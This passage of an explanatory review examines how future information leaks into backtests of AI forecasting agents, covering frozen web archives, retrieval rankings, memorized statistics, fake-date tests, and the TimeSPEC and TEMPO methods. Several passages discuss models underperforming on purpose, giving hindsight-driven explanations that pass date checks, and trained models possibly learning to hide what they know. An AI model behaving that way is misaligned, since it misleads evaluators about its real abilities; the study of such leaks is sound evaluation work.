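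Some of the results can also be explained without leakage. By law, Congress normally counts the electoral votes on 6 January, so an article about the Electoral College was relevant to that date long before 2021. A large research institute might rank well in a search for its home city anyway. The Yamal result is harder to explain that way, since Yamal is also a well-known gas-producing region in Russia, and few people outside Barcelona's fan forums had heard of the boy. The comparison with "June 18" is a useful control, but it is only one date. Saved copies of results pages from before each event would allow a much better test, because researchers could compare the old rankings with today's.

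None of these searches tested whether the ranking improves a forecast. The 93-question experiment gives weak, indirect evidence that the effect is small. Google's current system also selected the clean pages, so they should have improved the forecasts if its selection revealed much about the outcomes, but the mean Brier score barely changed. The evidence is weak because the experiment used one model that received dozens of pages at once, and most of the useful pages may have been among those removed. An agent that reads only the top three results might be affected more.

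Removing pages with later information can't solve the ranking problem, since every page the agent reads may already predate the cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* suggests ranking pages with a simple formula based on word counts, or with a language model trained before the cutoff. Either would probably find relevant pages less reliably than a modern search engine. A frozen archive has the same problem if a live search engine selects the pages the agent sees.

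## Frozen web archives and fixed document collections

An evaluator can avoid relying on a search engine's dates by saving web pages before the answer exists and letting the agent search only the saved copies. For the Carrow Point question, this would take three steps:

1. On 28 February 2025, the day before the benchmark's publication, the evaluator's software downloads pages about the lighthouse, its keepers and related subjects.
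2. The software stores the text of each page with its address and the time of the download.
3. During the test in February 2026, Birch has no internet connection. Its search tool and page-opening tool read only from the store.

Birch can still find the survey and the keeper's log, but not the copied dataset. If a visitor posted the answer under the survey in April 2025, the saved copy doesn't include that comment.

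The time a page was downloaded is much better evidence than its publication date that its text predates the search cutoff. A frozen archive also fixes which pages an agent can reach, so evaluators can test different models on the same material months apart.

The order of search results can still vary when the web pages are frozen. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) give agents a web snapshot dated 1 October 2026 for a set of engineering tasks in *OWE-Bench*, but warn that the snapshot does not control search rankings.

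### Bench to the Future

FutureSearch, the forecasting company that criticised the FiveThirtyNine backtest, has built three sets of past questions with stored web pages. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first set and called the method "pastcasting".

FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* describes how the company collects web pages about a question, such as whether Zohran Mamdani will become mayor of New York, while the outcome is still unknown. Its research agents look up everything they can find and usually return 10,000 to 20,000 web addresses, mostly of news articles but also of datasets, government filings and analysts' reports. The software then saves the pages in a database.

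| Edition | Questions | Date of the questions | Stored pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTF | 299 | Spring 2025 | Tens of thousands per question |
| BTF-2 | 1,417 | October 2025 | About 10,100 per question, 16.2 million in total |
| BTF-3 | 2,386 | From late April 2026 | Tens of thousands per question |

The figure of 299 comes from *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), the paper on BTF-2. The company later put the figure at about 150. BTF-2 has 16.2 million pages, but only about 8.7 million are unique because questions on related subjects share sources.

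Agents search these pages through a system called RetroSearch, which imitates Google. According to FutureSearch, it handles each query as follows:

1. It sends the query to a live service that returns Google results.
2. It looks for a stored copy of each result.
3. It removes any result without a stored copy.
4. A simple language model writes new snippets from the stored text.
5. It returns the remaining results in Google's usual format.

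The new snippets matter because Google's own may contain later information. But today's Google rankings still determine which stored pages the agent sees and their order, so later events can influence the results as they do in a live search. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, report that RetroSearch's developers acknowledge this possible leak. They add that the same query can return different results in different runs, so a frozen store does not make the whole test repeatable.

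### Does the live ranking help the forecasts?

Two experiments by Liptay and colleagues allow an indirect check for this leak, which they did not measure. In one, four models did their own research through RetroSearch. In the other, the same models could not search and received research summaries that an earlier project had prepared from the live web. The table shows the models' Brier scores (lower is better).

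| Model | Own research in RetroSearch | Prepared summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Only Opus did clearly better with RetroSearch, but all four models should have if today's rankings revealed much about the outcomes. Liptay and colleagues attribute Opus's improvement to finding information that the summaries missed, which is plausible. The comparison makes a large ranking leak less likely but can't rule out a small one, since the summaries may have been better than what some of the models found.

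Even a small leak could matter, because FutureSearch uses these benchmarks to compare systems that often differ by about 0.01 in Brier score. Two systems tested on the same archive both use the leaky ranking, but the one that searches more may benefit more from it. A direct test would run the same agent on the same stored pages twice, once with Google's current ranking and once with a ranking that uses only information from before the cutoff.

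### Hindcast and the Reddit archive

An evaluator can also start with an archive that someone else collected for another purpose. In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) used monthly dumps of Reddit from January 2024 to January 2026. They kept about 18.3 million posts and comments from 20 forums, including roughly 221,000 posts that started a discussion.

The questions come from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. Ye and colleagues set each search cutoff to the day before the market closed or 31 January 2026, whichever was earlier. The system checks that a post's timestamp is before the cutoff whenever the agent searches, opens a post, reads its comments or lists an author's other posts. The agent can narrow a search but can't change the cutoff.

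The search tool uses an embedding model instead of a live search engine. The model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The tool returns the stored posts whose lists are closest to the query's.

Ye and colleagues tested nine small and medium-sized open models on 216 markets, without search and then with it. Search improved the Brier score for eight of the nine. Qwen3-32B did best, improving from 0.234 to 0.179, while a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got worse, from 0.256 to 0.318. Even with search, three of the nine scored worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

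Search helped most with sports and awards, which Reddit users discuss in detail beforehand. It hurt most in entertainment, where nearly all the questions were about whether a particular song would reach number one in the charts. Most songs don't, and models without search usually predicted that a song wouldn't. With search, they treated fans' enthusiastic posts as evidence that it would. This result is useful because an archive that leaked the charts would have hidden the mistake.

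The size of the benefit is harder to generalise because of how Ye and colleagues chose the markets. They started with 3,427 markets that had a yes or no outcome. A language model searched the archive for evidence on both sides and scored how strongly the evidence supported the side that won. They kept only markets with strong evidence for the winning side, then balanced the yes and no outcomes and included a range of topics. Wang and colleagues object that this selection favours questions the archive already answers. An agent would probably gain less from searching Reddit for a typical Polymarket question.

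The cutoff may also come too late for some markets, because an event can be decided before its market closes. A post from the day before closing could then report the result, and freezing the posts doesn't prevent this. Ye and colleagues write that, in topics such as sports and awards, an agent that finds the right thread can read the answer in it.

The filter that removed posts with a voting score below 5 or fewer than three comments could cause a subtler leak. People can vote and comment after the cutoff, and they may favour posts that turned out to be right. The size of this leak depends on when the archive recorded the votes.

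Ye and colleagues also propose comparing each forecast with the market's price at the cutoff. Their main results table has no Brier score for the market, so it doesn't show whether any model matched the bettors.

### A fixed collection for BrowseComp

For a benchmark whose answers don't change, the collection needs to contain the evidence for each question but doesn't have to reproduce the web on a particular day. Chen, Ma and colleagues, in *BrowseComp-Plus*, built such a collection for BrowseComp:

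1. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and had it find web pages that supported every clue.
2. They dropped 124 questions for which o3 supplied no evidence and 137 for which they couldn't download all the pages.
3. Fourteen student annotators spent more than 400 hours checking the rest. They marked the passage that supported each clue and searched for missing evidence themselves. Of 1,005 questions, 830 passed.
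4. To make the search harder, GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, and the researchers added pages that Google returned for them.

The final collection has 100,195 documents. Each question has an average of 6.1 documents with evidence and about 76 meant to distract the agent. Because the evidence is marked, other researchers were later able to remove it and test agents without it.

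When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the marked evidence for each question, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. Annotators confirmed that the documents also supported the answers to the rest. When GPT-4.1 had to use a search tool instead, it answered at most 43.6% correctly, so most of its failures with search came from not finding or not reading the right documents.

Because the documents stay the same, an evaluator can change the retriever, the program that selects documents for a query, while keeping everything else fixed. BM25 is a keyword formula from the 1990s, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a modern embedding model. The table shows accuracy for models from 2025.

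| Model | No search | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 36.1% |

The better retriever added 14.2 points to GPT-5's score and more than doubled Opus 4's. With it, o3 outscored GPT-5 using BM25, although GPT-5 scored higher whenever both used the same retriever. Each company's agent may use a different search engine on the live web, so a ranking there can reflect the search engines as much as the models.

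The amount of text the tool shows from each document also affects scores. In the main test, agents saw only the first 512 tokens (words or word fragments) of each of the top five documents. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, its score with the better retriever rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

This collection could still contain leaks. Chen and colleagues gathered it after BrowseComp's release, so the download dates don't rule out pages that discuss the benchmark. But anyone can search all 100,195 documents for such pages and remove them permanently, which is much easier than keeping a blocklist for the live web up to date.

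### Ranking without later knowledge

An archive can keep later events out of its search results by using a ranking formula that depends only on the stored pages. BM25 does this by counting words. A page scores higher if it contains more of the query's words, and rare words count for more. The weight of a word is roughly

weight = ln(N / n)

where N is the number of pages in the archive and n is the number that contain the word. In an archive of a million pages, "keeper" might appear in 10,000 and "Carrow" in 10. Their weights would be about 4.6 and 11.5, so a page that mentions Carrow Point would rank well above one about a goalkeeper. The full formula also gives diminishing credit for repeated words and adjusts for the length of the page.

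Even these counts can include later information if they come from today's web, because a name that was obscure before the cutoff may now be common. Wang and colleagues therefore calculate them only from pages captured before the cutoff. The same query then returns the same results in every run.

BM25 can miss pages that express the same idea in different words. When Chen and colleagues entered complete BrowseComp questions as queries, BM25's top 100 results contained 4.7% of the evidence documents, compared with 47.7% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Agents find much of the missed evidence by trying many queries. Over a run of more than 20 searches, GPT-5 found 61.7% of the evidence with BM25 and 79.0% with the embedding model.

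An embedding model can leak later information into a search of a frozen archive, because its training text may describe events after the cutoff. For example, a recent model might place "jan 6" close to "Capitol riot" and rank pages about Capitol security highly when someone searches pages from 2019 for "jan 6". The evaluator can prevent this by using an embedding model trained before the cutoff.

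The loss in retrieval quality depends on how far back the test goes. A backtest set in 2015 would need a very old embedding model or BM25, but the forecasting model's own training limits most backtests to recent events. For BTF-3's questions from spring 2026, Qwen3-Embedding-8B from 2025 would be old enough, and the evaluator would lose only the improvements made since then. Evaluators testing recent questions therefore have little reason to accept either Google's current ranking or BM25's poorer results.

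Some agents can search without a ranking. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), an agent searches the BrowseComp-Plus documents with ordinary terminal commands instead of a search index. This removes the ranking as a source of leaks, though scanning every file would be slower in an archive of millions of pages.

### Missing pages and pages chosen for the test

An agent searching a frozen archive can find only the pages that were saved. Liptay and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 eight times on 200 difficult BTF-2 questions, and on 89 of them all eight runs gave the wrong outcome a probability above 50%. They could not tell how often these errors arose because the archive lacked the crucial information, because the agent reasoned badly, or because an unlikely event happened.

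Wang and colleagues estimated the effect of missing pages more directly. Their archive has about 20.1 million captures of news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles as they stood before 1 July 2026. They tested eight models on 287 questions without search, with the archive, and with the archive plus live web pages that a language model had screened for later information. The archive alone gave about four fifths of the improvement seen with both sources. For GPT-6 Astra, the Brier score fell from about 0.209 without search to 0.180 with the archive and 0.173 with both.

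The missing fifth came mainly from questions on technology, health and culture. Many of these were about whether something already announced, such as a drug approval or a film release, would happen on time, and the best information was often on company or regulators' websites. Some of the extra gain could also come from leaks that the screening missed, although Wang and colleagues found no model for which adding the web made a statistically clear difference.

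Archives built for particular questions have a further weakness, because they contain what earlier agents thought to look for. One BTF-2 question asked whether Brazil's lower house would approve a recycling bill by the end of 2025. Brazil was about to host the COP30 climate summit, which gave the government a strong reason to pass it. In one run, Opus 4.6 made 17 searches about the bill and none about the summit or the climate. If the agents that collected the pages had searched the same way, a better forecaster who thought of COP30 might have found nothing. (They had saved such pages, and a second run of Opus came across them.)

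BrowseComp-Plus has a similar bias, since o3 proposed the first set of evidence and the researchers dropped questions when that evidence was unusable. *CORE* (2026) also tests agents on BrowseComp-Plus questions in a much larger collection of 553 million web documents, which other people had gathered for a different purpose. Nobody chose those documents to suit the questions, but they may not contain every answer.

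A small collection can also be easier to search than the web. GPT-5 scored 70.1% with the better retriever in BrowseComp-Plus but 59.9% with a Google search service. Part of the difference may come from having only 100,195 documents to search. The collection also lacks interactive pages, videos and many PDFs. Its scores are useful for comparing agents under equal conditions, but they don't predict how often an agent will succeed on the live web.

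### Cost and ageing

FutureSearch gets results from a frozen archive within hours, while a live tournament takes months. Its *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) puts the cost at about $1 per forecast, or around $2,000 for one pass through an earlier BTF-3 set of 1,907 questions. The newest models at their highest settings cost more than three times as much. These figures cover the agent's work but not the original collection of the pages.

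Quick results also make it easier to overfit to one set of questions by keeping every change that happens to raise the score. FutureSearch acknowledges this and uses live tournaments as its final test. Outsiders can download the BTF-2 questions and research summaries, but they have to ask the company for access to RetroSearch, so they can't freely check the pages behind a result.

An archive's questions go out of date when newer models learn the outcomes in training. BTF-2's questions date from October 2025, and Claude Opus 4.7, which has a knowledge cutoff of January 2026, seemed to use later information when it answered them. Liptay and colleagues say their method needs new benchmarks periodically, which means collecting new pages while the next questions are still open.

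A general archive is easier to renew because news crawls and Reddit dumps continue whether or not anyone plans a test. An evaluator can write questions about last month and use pages saved at the time, but still has to wait until the events have resolved. Wang and colleagues' software can produce a set for any past date their news archive covers, and they have already made one for March 2026 as well as July.

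## Leaks that no search cutoff can stop

Neither a search cutoff nor a frozen archive changes what the model learned in training. Backtests are especially prone to this leak, because training data that covers years of news and statistics probably includes the outcomes of many past events.

### How far to trust a knowledge cutoff

Evaluators usually deal with this by asking only about events after the model's knowledge cutoff. But developers publish that date to tell users when answers may be out of date, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns that it does not guarantee that all the training data is older. The cutoff may apply only to the main stage of training, and data used in later stages, such as people's ratings of the model's answers, can be newer.

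The paper's example is a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When the researchers asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, the model replied that there was no public record of a meeting. After they added an instruction saying that its knowledge ran to November 2023, it correctly answered 15 November, a date not announced until 8 November. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove a leak. In October the press had already discussed a November meeting, so the model could have guessed the day. If it didn't guess, its first answer shows that a model can fail to give information it learned in training, so asking a model about its own cutoff is a poor check.

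The software around a model can leak too. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude app reportedly gave its model a standing instruction that mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration that January, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024. A backtest run through the app would have given the model news from after its cutoff.

Anthropic gives a cutoff of June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1, so the model's training data may overlap with the June 2026 problems in ArXivMath, a mathematics benchmark.

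*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* suggests either leaving a buffer of a few months after the model's stated training cutoff or using only events from after the model's release. The release date is a strict limit as long as the developer doesn't later change the weights or the system prompt.

Both remedies reduce the number of events available for testing. Alder has a cutoff of 30 June 2025, a release in November 2025 and a test day of 10 February 2026. A three-month buffer leaves about 19 weeks of usable events, and the release-date rule leaves between 10 and 14. Developers have also been shortening the gap between cutoff and release, so a buffer of a few months may now reach the release date anyway.

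### Remembered statistics

A ten-week window after the training data ends might include only one new quarterly figure for US GDP growth. Economists have therefore often tested models on years that the training data covers, and other economists have checked how much of that data the models have memorized.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o for past economic figures by name and date. For dates before its training cutoff, the model could give the exact level of the S&P 500 on some days, unemployment rates to a tenth of a percentage point, and precise quarterly GDP growth. They found no such recall for dates after the cutoff.

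They argue that a backtest can't measure forecasting ability if the model has memorized the figures. A correct forecast could come from skill or recall, and a wrong one could come from a lack of skill or from the model playing someone who doesn't know the figure. Recall tests can't show that a model hasn't memorized a figure, since a different prompt might bring it out.

Some researchers try to prevent recall by hiding names and dates. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o a transcript of a company's call with investors in which a placeholder replaced every name, number, place and date. The model still identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen, the first quarter and the year 2018. The transcript still contained some clues, including references to "design centers" and a change in the tax laws. GPT-4o also identified the company in every masked call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

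*Total Recall?*, by Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) at the US Federal Reserve, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory was less exact. Its typical error for the 2010s was 0.07 percentage points for unemployment and 0.15 for inflation, but about 1.1 for GDP growth, which varies more from quarter to quarter.

The model also mixed up different versions of the same figure. Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of GDP growth and revise it later. When Crane and colleagues asked the model for the first estimate, its answers most closely matched a blend of roughly two-thirds first estimate and one-third revised figure. A forecaster at the time had only the first estimate, so the model's answers reflected corrections that the agencies had not yet made.

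They also tested whether the model could identify which figures had been published by a given date. For every day in a 60-week period starting in January 2014, they told it to assume it was 5 p.m. that day and asked ten times, for each of 13 economic indicators, for the latest month with published data. On 20.2% of days, more than half of the answers for at least one indicator named data that was still unpublished. In early January 2015, for example, most of its answers for the jobs report named December, but the December report wasn't out yet. The report normally appears in the first week of the month, but that time it came out on the 9th.

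These are the kinds of mistake a person with a hazy memory would make. They still matter in a backtest, because a forecaster who knows a figure's release date only to within a few days will sometimes use the figure before it was released.

### The same forecast with a different date

Recall tests show what a model remembers, but not whether the memory affects its forecasts. Two economists at the Bank of Russia, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, found a way to check this without having to know what an honest forecast would look like. They give the model the same economic figures under two different dates:

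1. The prompt gives the date as 15 May 2005, with a US interest rate of 3.0%, growth of 3.6% and inflation of 3.5%. The model must forecast the interest rate a year ahead, using no knowledge from after 15 May 2002 except these figures.
2. The prompt is the same, except that the date is 15 February 2030.

A model that obeys its instructions has the same information in both cases, so its forecasts should follow the same distribution. Eliseev and Seleznev tested this by running each version 100 times for each of 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, and they repeated the test for inflation and growth. Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 all failed the test on all three quantities.

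The differences were most noticeable around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. Given the figures from November 2008 with their true date, the models mostly described the start of a recession, but they gave more weight to the risk of inflation when the same figures were dated 2030. DeepSeek's explanations often mentioned no forbidden event and looked reasonable, so only comparing the answers across dates gave a reason to suspect them.

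A model can fail this test without using information from after the forecast date, because the instruction also bans the three years before that date, which an ordinary backtest would let the model use. Eliseev and Seleznev found few direct references to later events in the answers they read. The models failed again in a second test, which moved the limit up to the forecast date, but even without leakage a model would know more about the background to 2005 than to 2030. Qwen3 produced one clear leak in that test, when its inflation forecast for August 2008 cited the collapse in oil prices of late 2008 and early 2009.

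A model could also react to a date for reasons unrelated to memory. To check, the researchers set the limit close to the models' release and varied the forecast date up to 2035. The forecasts usually shifted much less than they had between the true and fake dates, so such reactions can explain only part of the result.

### Telling a model to ignore later events

Most backtests on remembered years rely on an instruction to disregard anything after a certain date. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, measured how well this works with three models from 2024. For share prices and event dates, they first confirmed that a model could recall the answer, since it can't leak what it never learned. The tasks were:

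- **Share prices:** forecast the price of a large US technology company a year ahead. A forecast within 3% of the real price counts as a leak.
- **Event dates:** give the exact date of an unexpected event, such as a disaster, when the pretended date is a week, a month or a year earlier. The correct date counts as a leak.
- **Wikipedia facts:** list facts about a topic. A fact that appears in the latest version of the article but not in the version from the pretended date counts as a leak.
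- **Research papers:** list notable papers in a field from the year so far. A paper that came out on or after the pretended date counts as a leak.

In the table, the first figure in each pair is the leakage rate when the prompt only stated the pretended date, and the second is the rate when the prompt also told the model not to use later information.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
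|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 86.6% → 7.2% | 86.6% → 43.9% | 36.2% → 5.9% |
| Event dates, a week ahead | 67.3% → 38.0% | 60.3% → 26.7% | 97.4% → 97.7% |
| Event dates, a year ahead | 12.1% → 3.5% | 27.9% → 1.9% | 86.1% → 71.7% |
| Wikipedia facts | 12.5% → 10.2% | 19.8% → 20.8% | 13.8% → 14.0% |
| Research papers | 82.0% → 86.1% | 66.2% → 80.5% | 78.4% → 77.3% |

The instruction worked best on share prices, but GPT-4o's improvement there is misleading. The average gap between its forecasts and those of human analysts grew from $72 to $491, so it avoided the real price largely by giving wild numbers. Gemini reduced its leaks while staying about as close to the analysts' forecasts as before.

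The instruction did not help on research papers. Asking the models to check their own answers for later information cut Gemini's rate to 38.5% and Claude's to 40.3%, but GPT-4o's stayed at about 81%.

The event questions are a harsh test because they ask for the date of an event that hasn't happened yet on the pretended date. The only acceptable response is to decline to answer, which has little to do with forecasting. The three models are also old now, although the newer ones that Eliseev and Seleznev tested had trouble with a very similar instruction.

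Two studies tried the instruction on economic forecasts. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and forecast whether quarterly GDP growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time before 2010, 98.0% from then until its real cutoff, and 40% after that. The 40% figure covers at most about eight quarters, so it is a poor measure of the model's true ability, but nobody forecasts GDP with 98% accuracy. Crane and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors grew only modestly when they told it to forecast a quarter instead of recalling it.

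A model may also follow the instruction by forecasting badly on purpose, so a backtest that relies on the instruction may give a score that is too high or too low.

### TimeSPEC, which dates each claim in an answer

If a model won't reliably hold back what it knows, an evaluator can inspect the reasons it gives. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split a model's explanation into separate factual claims and look up when each one became public. They then weight each claim by its effect on the forecast:

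leakage = Σ |φᵢ| × ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|

Here ℓᵢ is 1 if claim i became public only after the cutoff and 0 if it was public earlier. The weight φᵢ is the claim's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. It is the average change in the forecast's score from adding the claim, across every possible order of adding the claims.

Suppose a model forecasts an election and supports its forecast with four claims. Three were public at the time and have weights of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10. The fourth, that the favourite withdrew a month after the cutoff, has a weight of 0.30. Only a quarter of the claims leaked, but the leakage is 60%, because the leaked claim has 0.30 of the total weight of 0.50. Calculating the weights exactly for 15 claims would require a forecast from each of 32,768 combinations of claims, so the researchers estimate them from a sample.

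Their system, TimeSPEC, uses the same checks to produce a cleaner forecast:

1. The model searches with a date filter and drafts a forecast with reasons.
2. A supervisor, also a language model, splits the reasons into claims and removes those from after the cutoff.
3. If it removed any, the model searches again with different queries and writes a new draft.
4. The supervisor checks the new draft.
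5. The model makes its final forecast from the question and the approved claims alone.

The researchers tested this on 2,769 yes/no questions. For 1,942 of them, the outcome was known before every model's knowledge cutoff. They ran the models with and without search, and with and without supervision. Without search, supervision meant that the model reviewed its own answer. The table gives leakage, then the Brier score.

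| Search | Supervision | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5.2%, 0.195 | 2.7%, 0.132 | 1.0%, 0.161 |
| No | Yes | 1.6%, 0.201 | 1.7%, 0.132 | 0.8%, 0.160 |
| Yes | No | 13.1%, 0.146 | 8.9%, 0.122 | 4.7%, 0.158 |
| Yes | Yes (TimeSPEC) | 1.8%, 0.161 | 1.0%, 0.126 | 0.8%, 0.161 |

Search improved the forecasts but more than doubled the leakage, despite the date filter. Supervision removed most of that leakage. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a good backtest needs both search and supervision. This fits Qwen's results well, but for Claude the full system did no better than a plain prompt.

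The other 827 questions resolved after every model's training cutoff, so the models couldn't have already learned the outcomes. Without search, leakage on these questions was at most 0.6%, which suggests that the measure rarely wrongly flags a model's own statements. With date-filtered search, leakage was 17% to 19%, which is good independent evidence that the filters let later pages through.

Leakage also mattered more for some subjects than others. In a further test with Qwen, the average error in estimating basketball players' new salaries was about 11% with filtered search without supervision and about 31% with TimeSPEC. The two methods performed nearly equally on US Supreme Court cases, presumably because past rulings and the arguments already reveal a good deal about the outcome. Zhang and colleagues attribute such gaps to leaks. That could overstate the effect of leakage, because the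 supervisor can also reject legitimate evidence. For instance, it treats a claim dated only "2023" as if it became public on 31 December.

The larger weakness is that TimeSPEC checks what a model writes but not what it learned in training. Zhang and colleagues say that no unchecked knowledge can influence the final forecast, but the model that makes the forecast still has the outcome in its weights and could select the permitted facts that support it. DeepSeek's reasonable-looking forecasts for 2008 suggest that an explanation can pass every date check and still depend on hindsight.

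### TEMPO, which trains a model to respect the date

TimeSPEC repeats its checks for every question. In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) instead train the model to leave information from after the forecast date out of its answers. They don't try to erase facts, since a fact from 2021 that would be a leak in a forecast dated 2020 is proper evidence in one dated 2022.

For each training question, the model writes a group of answers, each with a dated list of evidence. A checker counts the claims in each answer that come from after the question's cutoff. If any answer in the group contains such a claim, every answer gets a reward of exp(−0.5n), where n is the number of leaked claims in that answer. An answer with no leaks then gets 1, an answer with one leak gets 0.61, and an answer with two gets 0.37. The reward depends on accuracy only when no answer in the group has a leak, so a model can't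 make up for a leak with a better forecast.

Zhang and Stadie trained two Qwen models separately on three tasks: ranking shares, estimating athletes' salaries and predicting court rulings. The table shows the share of claims that leaked.

| Model and task | Instruction only | Date-filtered search | TimeSPEC | TEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, shares | 5.4% | 9.8% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, salaries | 8.1% | 18.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
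| Qwen3-30B, rulings | 2.2% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, shares | 12.7% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, salaries | 11.9% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, rulings | 2.1% | 4.0% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

TEMPO cut leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. TimeSPEC did slightly better in five of the six cases, but TEMPO needs only one pass per question after training. Training took about six hours for each model and task and requires access to the model's weights.

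Search with a hard date filter increased leakage in four of the six cases. The worst case was salaries with Qwen3-30B, where the search returned details of the contracts the model was supposed to estimate. Search reduced leakage in the two cases where the model leaked most without it, possibly because the retrieved evidence replaced remembered facts.

It is less clear that the trained models stopped using their memory. Training and testing both rely on the same kind of date check, so a model can do well by learning to write reasons that pass that check. Rewarding accuracy on past events could encourage the model to choose old evidence that fits an outcome it remembers. Lopez-Lira and colleagues raise this objection to any training meant to make a model forget, because nobody can tell from its answers alone whether it forgot or learned to hide what it knows.

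The share rankings are a reason to take the objection seriously. They cover December 2019 to June 2020, when the pandemic upset the markets in ways few could have foreseen. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the trained models scored about 0.63. The untrained models scored 0.48 and 0.50 on share questions from after their original training. Zhang and Stadie regard this gap as evidence of real forecasting, but remembering which companies did well in the pandemic would also produce it. Testing the trained models on the newer questions would help settle which explanation is right, since a real improvement in forecasting should carry over to them.

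### Questions that give away their answers

A backtest can leak even if the model remembers nothing and never searches, because the evaluator can ask only questions whose answers are already known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* illustrates this with a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a backtest run in 2025 could include the question only if the answer was no.

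The same reasoning works on any question that resolved before its deadline. Danny Halawi's earlier forecasting paper used questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including one on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. A "no" could not have been confirmed until 2036, so the answer had to be "yes". *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset, and at least 10% in another called PROPHET, revealed their answers this way.

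The effect on a score is modest but not negligible. If a model with a Brier score of 0.20 used this reasoning to get 10% of the questions exactly right, its score would improve to 0.18. To benefit, the model must infer that it is in a backtest and have a rough estimate of the real date. The paper did not show that any model had done this.

The remedy is to keep only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the day of the test. That rule would exclude the questions about Sudan and the Queen, but it would also make the dataset smaller.

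Questions written from news reports after the event can also give away their answers. News covers things that happened much more than things that didn't, and a question based on a report tends to include oddly specific details. One dataset included a question about whether someone would find a body inside a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand. The dataset's creators had added altered questions with the opposite answer, but simple classifiers could still use such patterns to answer over 80% of the yes/no questions correctly.

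### Unresolved questions and models trained on older text

Live tests such as Metaculus's tournament, ForecastBench and FutureX avoid all these leaks because their questions are about events that haven't happened yet. According to Zhang and colleagues, ForecastBench, a public benchmark, collects questions every night from four forecasting platforms and five databases, and draws a new set every two weeks. LiveBrowseComp's fresh questions also protect against models answering from memory, but the answers are already online.

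A live test can take months or years, and by then developers have usually replaced the model. Eliseev and Seleznev observe that models more than two months old seldom rank in the top ten on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Researchers who want quick results from a live test have to favour questions that resolve soon, and these may not show how well a model forecasts the more distant future.

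Live questions can have other faults. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* examined 6,402 ForecastBench questions and found that about half came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed a few fixed templates. An agent with web access can also look up a prediction market's current forecast and copy it. It would then match the human crowd without any skill of its own, so the paper recommends measuring how much a system improves on the crowd.

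Chance is a problem as well, because many outcomes can depend on one event. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a system that treated one candidate's victory as certain could have gained on dozens of questions about 2025 if that candidate won. If enough systems are tested, one that makes such a bet is likely to outscore a more careful forecaster. Testing over several separate periods reduces the problem, but each added period makes the test take longer.

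The alternative is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date, as with Time Machine GPT, ChronoGPT and DatedGPT. Such a model can't have learned about later events, so an evaluator can test it on decades of past questions at once. But each cutoff needs a separately trained model, so a backtest with monthly cutoffs over five years would take 60. According to Eliseev and Seleznev, existing models of this kind are several orders of magnitude smaller than modern ones. This makes them much less capable, so a clean backtest of one is weak evidence of how a large model would forecast.

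The model's developers also need to know when each training text was written, because an old page with later additions leaks newer information through training data just as it does through search.
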